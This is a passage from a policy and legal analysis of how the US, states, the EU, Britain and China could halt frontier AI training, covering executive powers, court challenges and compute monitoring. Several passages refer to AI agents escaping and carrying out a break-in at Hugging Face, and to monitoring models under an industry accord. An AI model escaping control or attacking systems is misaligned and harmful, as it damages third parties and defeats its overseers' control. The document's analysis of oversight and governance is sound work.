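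None of this stopped Anthropic from building models, and it released Fable and Mythos in June, during the dispute. The Pentagon was not asking it to stop training, so the episode is only a rough guide to what a boycott aimed at training would achieve. But the leading developers earn most of their money from private customers and could probably survive without federal sales. Pressure on the big cloud companies might work better, because they have large government contracts and AI developers rent computing power from them.

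### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the Fable letter, Trump had signed an order that seemed to take the opposite approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

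The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing of AI development or release. This is weaker than a promise not to require licences. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time.

Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers could decline to take part and that the order did not define the models it covered. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear which models fell under it. The paper's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

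That description seems fair, because Commerce can punish a company that stays out. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Taking part does not guarantee protection. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before release but still received the letter.

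OpenAI went along with a request of this kind in June. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown, evidently describing the same launch, says a developer showed the government what its models could do and released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release. The government thus got a delay without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

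### The September accord and the NSA's request

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord adds no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

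The White House later added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. If Congress passed a moratorium, auditors who watch training could help check that runs had stopped. But the accord does not limit what a company may train, and it has no penalty for missed deadlines.

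The closest the government has come to asking for a halt on research is an NSA request about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in widely used encryption and reported them to the government. The NSA then asked both companies to pause such research except in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

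The companies seem to have accepted some of this and resisted the rest. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they restricted internal access to the findings and withheld their testing methods. But in a joint statement on 5 December, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as a sign that the work was continuing. If two companies already working closely with the government would not clearly agree to suspend one narrow line of research, a request to suspend all frontier training would probably fail too.

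### How far a president could go

A president can probably delay the release of a particular model for several weeks. Commerce can send an export letter the same day, and a company with a product to launch may prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit. Stopping a release for a year would be much harder. Customers and developers would have time to sue, on free speech and administrative-law grounds as well as those Legion raised, and a developer that checked customers' citizenship could keep selling in the United States. Some members of Congress evidently think the existing powers are not enough. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

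Existing law gives a president little power to stop AI training. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is the only one of these powers that could plausibly stop a domestic training run directly, and a president would have to use it for a purpose Congress probably did not intend. Restrictions on chip imports and foreign staff would slow companies down, perhaps considerably over a few years, but a company that already had its chips and staff could still start a run the next day. In a declared war, or after an AI system had caused a disaster, judges might accept a much broader reading of the Act. Even then, a halt would last only as long as the president wanted, and a company that expected the policy to change could use the time to prepare its next run.

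## How courts would review a moratorium

AI companies would probably challenge a training halt within days, and their best arguments would depend on whether Congress or the executive ordered it. They could raise free speech and property objections against either, but executive officials would also have to show that Congress authorized the halt and that they used that authority reasonably.

### Free speech: is training a model expression?

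The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A judge would first have to decide whether training a model is speech, because that affects how good the government's reasons must be:

- If training is only conduct, the halt has to be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim (the "rational basis" test). Governments nearly always win.
- If the halt burdens expression regardless of its content, the government must show that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny").
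- If the law targets speech because of what it says, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny"). Governments usually lose.

The nearest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules treated it as a weapon and required a licence. In *Bernstein*, a district court held that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The panel's ruling covered source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the version a machine runs. The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected, but said judges should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

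In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They think training algorithms are probably speech, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. Weights probably are not, in their view, because nobody writes them or can read them as ideas. If they are right, a company could publish its training method and still be forbidden to run it at scale.

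The lawyer Paradis (2024) argues the reverse in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis argues that a language model's training data is speech and that developers use editorial judgement in selecting it. The Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), so Paradis sees the weights as a compilation of speech, and a law limiting a model's size as similar to a law limiting the resolution of a picture. In Paradis's view, it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD either.

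The comparison between a model and a CD is weak, because a model can produce text that nobody chose, whereas a CD reproduces a chosen recording. The argument about editorial judgement is better, because a developer shapes what its model says by choosing which sources to train on. But a threshold of 10^25 operations applies equally to a model trained on scripture and one trained on software, and the developer can still express any viewpoint in a smaller model. The threshold therefore looks like a rule about quantity, and courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

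A developer's best reply might be *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Computing power is to a language model roughly what paper is to a newspaper. However, Minnesota wanted only revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. The government defending a moratorium would argue that large training runs are dangerous in a way that small ones are not, and it would need evidence for this. A threshold of 10^24 operations would be harder to defend than one of 10^26, because it would stop many more harmless models.

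A law triggered by what a model can say, such as how to make a biological weapon, is more likely to face strict scrutiny, but it might survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits help with biological weapons better than it fits loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

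### Limits on research and on what models say

Courts would be much more likely to strike down the limits on AI research that some supporters of a moratorium want. Scientific papers are clearly speech, and an order not to publish one is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

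The government did win such an order in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The government could also point to tested hydrogen bombs as evidence of the danger. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can do real damage, but it falls far short of showing that a particular paper on training methods would cause a catastrophe.

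Mark and Scher warn that a complete moratorium on development could also come close to a prior restraint, if courts decide that AI is protected. They think licensing would be safer if it had clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge. Prior restraint seems a bigger problem for a ban on releasing finished models than for a halt on training, which doesn't suppress any particular message.

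Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot go ahead. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes this as the first federal ruling that a model's output is not protected, though the judge left room to revisit the question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the ruling is contrary to law and logic. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) places outputs in less protected categories. Mark and Scher take the middle view that a model has no speech rights of its own but a person who uses one to write something does. That person could still use existing models during a training halt, so this dispute matters more for restrictions on use than for a halt on training.

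A pending case may show how strictly judges will review AI laws. Musk's AI company is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company wants strict scrutiny, California wants rational basis review, and the trial judge chose a standard in between. The legal think tank LawAI notes that the judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win on free speech grounds. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that appeals judges seemed sceptical of the company's case on 18 November. But the law requires developers to speak, so even a broad ruling for the company would not settle whether a government can stop them from training models.

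### Property: would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government must therefore pay if it seizes a data centre, but if it only restricts the centre's use, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). That test considers how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. The main exception is for rules that leave land with no economic use, which normally require compensation. The Supreme Court set out this exception in *Lucas* (1992), where a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new state law made them worthless.

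The leading case on temporary halts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake from polluted runoff. The landowners argued that the agency had taken the whole value of their land for those 32 months. By six votes to three, the Court refused to treat that period as a separate piece of property. It reasoned that the land would recover its value when the halt ended, and that planners who had to pay for every delay might rush their work. But the Court left open claims under the case-by-case test from *Penn Central*, and suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

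Developers could keep running and selling their existing models, which would leave them better off in one way than the Tahoe owners, but delay would hurt them more. Owners around the lake waited 25 years on average between buying a lot and building on it, so 32 months was about a ninth of the usual wait. If an AI chip is useful for five years, 32 months is more than half its life. A half-trained model might also be obsolete by the time the halt ended, though less so if its rivals had stopped too. A claim under *Penn Central* would therefore get stronger as the halt went on. But companies that have publicly asked for regulation would struggle to argue that they did not expect it.

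The government is more likely to owe compensation if it forces a company to destroy a model. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Deleting every copy would destroy that property, and ending the moratorium would not restore it. But judges disagree about whether the rule requiring compensation for a total loss of value applies to property other than land.

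The government could argue that it does not have to pay for removing a danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease without paying the owners for them. That argument is strongest for a superintelligence built in defiance of a ban, and weaker for a model that was legal when its developer trained it. Storing such a model's weights under seal would be cheaper than destroying them, if officials could keep them safe.

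Property claims are more likely to make a moratorium expensive than to stop it, because the usual remedy is money. Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of trade secrets to arbitration. An appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts tobacco-ingredient law that provided no way to compensate the companies.

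### Arbitrary decisions: the drilling moratorium

Even an agency with clear authority can lose in court if it reasons badly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives, and explain how the facts led to its choice.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) is a warning to anyone drafting a moratorium after a disaster. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. The law let him suspend drilling that threatened serious harm. But companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium,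 mainly for these reasons:

- It covered drilling in more than 500 feet of water, but the report behind it discussed the risks beyond 1,000 feet.
- It stopped 33 rigs that already had permits, without any analysis of whether they were dangerous. Most had passed inspection since the explosion.
- Salazar had apparently not considered suspending rigs one at a time until they met new safety rules.
- The report did not explain how long the safety measures would take.
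- The report implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it.

Feldman asked whether all aeroplanes were dangerous because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, thought the comparison supported the government, since it would be reasonable to ground a fleet after a crash until somebody found the cause (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). Guest has a point when the cause is unknown and the aircraft share a design, but an agency relying on this argument has to explain what the projects it halts have in common.

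Salazar withdrew the order on 12 July and issued another based on the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth. The Fifth Circuit then declined to decide whether Feldman had been right about the first order (*Hornbeck v. Salazar*). Feldman held the department in contempt for the second moratorium (ELR, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar*, 2011), but the appeals court disagreed the next year (ELR, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, 2012). In a later case about slow permits, Feldman wrote that the two moratoria had lasted about five months in total (*Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana). The government therefore got most of the delay it wanted despite losing the first case.

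An AI agency would need to justify its threshold as carefully as Salazar should have justified his 500-foot threshold. If it chose 10^25 operations, it would need evidence that models above that level were dangerous and a reason not to choose 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 would help justify the lower threshold. If the agency acted after one company's agents escaped, it would need evidence that other companies' models shared the weakness. It would also have to explain why audits or orders against individual companies were not enough, what it would do during the halt and how long that would take. It should report expert disagreement honestly. The agency must have all this in the record when it decides, because courts disregard reasons its lawyers offer later.

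Mark and Scher describe the usual rulemaking procedure as a White House review of up to 90 days, public comment for 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these take up to eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, it would fall almost fivefold in that time. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation officials did in 2003 for a rule against pilots who posed a security risk. Congress can also waive the procedure, and a moratorium statute should probably do so, at least for lowering the threshold.

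### Who made the decision: major questions and delegation

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the words "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise the agency to restructure the energy market. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

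Halting frontier training would be a clear case for the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has the power to restrict frontier development in general, and that Congress must grant it explicitly. The government's best reply is that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it in that area. But the tariff ruling of February 2026 suggests that a president cannot count on courts to read emergency powers broadly.

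The nondelegation doctrine, by contrast, bars Congress from handing over its power to make law. In practice, a statute need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and in 2001 it upheld an instruction to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". An Act that let officials stop "harmful AI" with no further guidance would invite a challenge. Congress should be able to avoid this problem by setting a threshold of 10^25 training operations and letting the agency lower it if it finds that smaller runs have become as dangerous.

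Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) with part of a sentencing law for repeat offenders. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is vulnerable to this challenge because a developer may not know before a training run whether the result will count as superintelligence. A court could strike down the definition of superintelligence and leave the compute-based pause in force.

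### An executive order compared with an Act of Congress

The TikTok cases show how much it matters whether the president or Congress acts. In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the app under emergency powers, largely because the statute did not allow it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld that law unanimously in January 2025, assuming that intermediate scrutiny applied and deferring to Congress's judgement about national security. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, so the burden on speech was far more obvious than it would be with a limit on training runs. But the law concerned control by a foreign adversary, which a halt on American developers would not.

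The strongest challenge to a halt ordered under existing law is therefore that Congress never authorised it, and good evidence of danger would not supply that authority. If Congress passed an Act that clearly imposed the halt, the major questions objection would no longer apply, and courts do not review Acts for arbitrariness under the Administrative Procedure Act. The strongest challenge would then be on free speech grounds, which would probably defeat a ban on publishing research but not a halt based on compute.

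A developer might not need to win the whole case, though, because a judge can suspend a rule while the case continues. Feldman did so 25 days after the drilling moratorium began. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited most such orders to protecting the parties who sued, although judges may still be able to set aside an agency's rule for everyone. If one developer won an order that protected only itself, it could resume training while its rivals had to wait, giving them reason to sue too.

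## What US states, the European Union, Britain and China could do

If the US federal government does not act, other governments could try to halt AI development, but most of them have more power over a model's release than its training. California and New York can demand documents, the European Commission can take a model off the European market, and Chinese regulators can block a chatbot's public release, but none of them has halted frontier training.

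### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public and encourage innovation. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not authorize officials to stop a training run or a release.

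SB 53 comes closest to requiring a halt when a company has already promised one. If a large developer's framework commits it to stop training when a model fails a certain test, continuing would break the law. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than a leading training run costs. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

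Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version she signed prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as killing or seriously injuring 100 people. The amended law of March 2026 drops that prohibition and a compulsory annual audit, and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

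One surviving provision resembles licensing in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the Act and could probably demand more reports, but a rule that halted training would be hard to defend under a law about transparency.

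State legislatures have considered stronger measures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains this requirement. It also finds that most of the state bills that became law resembled what companies already did.

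### How far a state could go

Unlike Congress, a state does not need a specific grant of power from the Constitution to pass a law, so California could ban training runs above 10^25 operations. The main practical problem is that companies would leave. Several of the largest AI data centres are in Texas and Tennessee, and a developer based in San Francisco could also move the engineers who direct its training runs.

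Instead, California could ban the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training happened. The Constitution's commerce clause stops states from discriminating against businesses in other states or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were elsewhere. A ban on selling AI models might survive too if it treated all developers alike. It would pressure companies that wanted Californian customers, but they could still train the models and use them internally.

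Congress could override either law, but so far the federal government has tried to do this mostly without legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists President Trump's December 2025 order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the commission cannot pre-empt state law alone. EPIC is probably right, but political pressure can still block state bills. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

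The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), would prevent states from halting AI training for three years. States could not enact or enforce laws specifically about developing AI models during that time, though they could still regulate how people use AI within their borders (AI Central's *Free to Build*).

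The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on training does not clearly fall under any of these, so the act might not block it. A company would argue that Congress had decided to let developers train frontier models subject to certain duties, and that a state ban conflicted with that decision.

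On 19 November Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should remain in force. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A halt on training would presumably count as more protective, though the bill would have to specify who decides that. Since Democrats will control both chambers from January, this approach now looks more likely to pass than a three-year freeze.

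Some defenders of state power would leave the risks that motivate a moratorium to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But at a debate in December he wanted states to keep matters such as fraud and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

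### California's nuclear moratorium

If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety, a state might still be able to slow AI development for other reasons. In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two electricity companies sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode the moratorium.

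In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let California's nuclear moratorium stand, but only because of the reason California gave for it. The federal government controlled nuclear safety, so a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would have been invalid. States kept their traditional control over economic questions, such as whether they needed a new plant and where to put it. California said its concern was economic, because without permanent disposal of spent fuel, storage pools could fill up and reactors might have to close, leaving customers with unpredictable costs. The Court accepted this without investigating the legislators' real motives. The result surprised many observers, according to an editors' note to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

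No federal law yet controls AI safety as completely as the Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear safety, so for now a state can openly give safety as its reason. If that changed, a state could follow the example of California's nuclear law and stop new AI data centres because of electricity prices or water shortages. A judge could accept an economic reason for California's law because it made economic sense. A ban on training would be much harder to defend this way, because a limit of 10^25 operations would stop a large run in an efficient data centre while allowing any amount of inference, which also uses electricity.

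### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than any American state law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and kept that enforcement date.

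To take a model off the market, the Commission would probably proceed roughly as follows:

1. It asks the provider for documents, perhaps after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
2. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or has experts do so.
3. It may open a discussion with the provider, who can offer binding commitments.
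4. Under Article 93, it can then request changes. It can demand measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary and appropriate, it can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission has apparently not yet used these powers to have a frontier model withdrawn.

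Article 93 applies to one model at a time, and to the European market. The Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and it excludes models built only for scientific research. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a view that a model meant for the European market must comply from the start of development, but that enforcement must wait until launch. If that is right, a developer has a reason to be careful during training, because it may otherwise be unable to sell the model. But the rule gives the Commission no power over a company that never intends to sell the model.

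Regulators will struggle to justify a halt if they never hear about incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and current reporting laws could miss such incidents. OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks that this model could not have triggered the EU AI Act's reporting duty on its own. The duty probably applied because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, also took part. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks that cause no physical damage count as serious incidents under the Act. LawAI points out a similar gap in California, where three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require physical harm or a catastrophe to have happened already.

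A general halt on training would need a new EU law. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and the member governments would have to agree to it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A single member state could not easily act sooner because, according to the AI Act's preamble, the Act prevents national restrictions on developing AI systems unless it allows them. National security is an exception, and a government might try to use it to stop a dangerous project within its borders.

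### Britain

Britain has no law specifically about frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies, but it cannot stop a company from training or releasing one.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 contains the closest thing Britain has to a power to halt training. It lets ministers make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

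An escaped AI system that was disrupting hospitals would probably meet this test, but a forecast that next year's models will be dangerous probably would not. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a court would have little precedent to follow if a developer sued.

Other British powers apply only to transfers of technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a deal that gives someone control of a sensitive company or asset. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could use the Act to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI laboratory or its model weights, but not to stop the laboratory from training a model for itself.

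In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea. By the end of 2025, ministers had not published a bill. Backbench MP Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence goes much further than Labour promised, but few backbench bills become law.

If Parliament passed a moratorium, it would be safer from legal challenge than an American one, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. It would also affect one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Google could continue the work with staff and data centres elsewhere.

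### China

The Chinese government checks generative AI mainly before it reaches the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators test, among other things, how the model answers politically sensitive questions. They can order changes to a service that breaks the rules or suspend it, and can have foreign services blocked.

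This process can delay a public release by months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators approved it. However, the rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a much more capable model and keep it in-house without registering it.

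Since December 2023, China's research ethics rules have required organisations to get an ethics committee's approval before starting sensitive AI research. Outside experts must also review some projects, including work on models that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that could endanger health or safety. A committee can refuse approval, so these rules could in principle stop a training run. But the committees usually belong to the organisations doing the research, and the rules are meant for judging individual projects.

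In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Like the American export letter to Anthropic, such controls restrict where a model goes but would not stop a company from training at home.

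Beijing could probably do more than its written rules provide for. Chinese companies depend on the state's goodwill for licences, finance and data centres, and officials can give instructions without publishing a regulation. In 2025, for example, regulators reportedly told big technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an instruction to stop training models above some limit, and would have little hope of overturning the instruction in court.

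It is much less clear that China's leaders want to give that instruction. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against a disorderly AI race and compared safety measures to a car's brakes. That April, Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI safe and controllable. But in August the government set a target for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of users by 2027. The government seems to want fast development under state supervision, though it might accept limits as part of an agreement with the United States.

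### When the developers are abroad

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can still close their markets to one. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI did not have to stop training models elsewhere.

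A developer will generally comply with a government's demands only if complying costs less than losing access to that government's market. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the European Union. It will probably accept an audit that costs 1% of its revenue, but it would rather give up its European revenue than stop training worldwide while its rivals continue. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new Llama model in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept building models. Governments with large markets would have more influence if they acted together, especially if they promised to readmit companies as soon as those companies complied.

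A country that hosts data centres has more direct control. It can cut off their electricity or make it a crime to run a forbidden training job there, whatever the developer's nationality. The developer may then move the job to another country, but only if it can find enough chips there.

A government can slow developers beyond the reach of its courts by controlling the supply of chips. The United States restricts China's supply, though not consistently. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. In November it issued a rule to deal with Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. A bill in Congress would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

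The Netherlands could slow the growth of the world's stock of AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. If it also blocked exports to Taiwan and the United States, growth would slow after a few years. Refusing spare parts and repairs would affect existing factories sooner. But the United States could retaliate effectively, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego.

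## How a halt would be monitored and enforced

A government that ordered a halt would have to check that developers had stopped, and their hardware is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are and what they are used for, and prosecutors would need evidence of any illegal use.

Much of the research on monitoring and enforcing a halt comes from people who want one. Aaron Scher, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett wrote *The Closing Window* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. A member of PauseAI co-wrote *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. These researchers have a reason to present enforcement as workable, though they also report several ways it could fail.

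### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Suppose a company does 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the site draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Using fewer chips makes the site less conspicuous but the run much longer:

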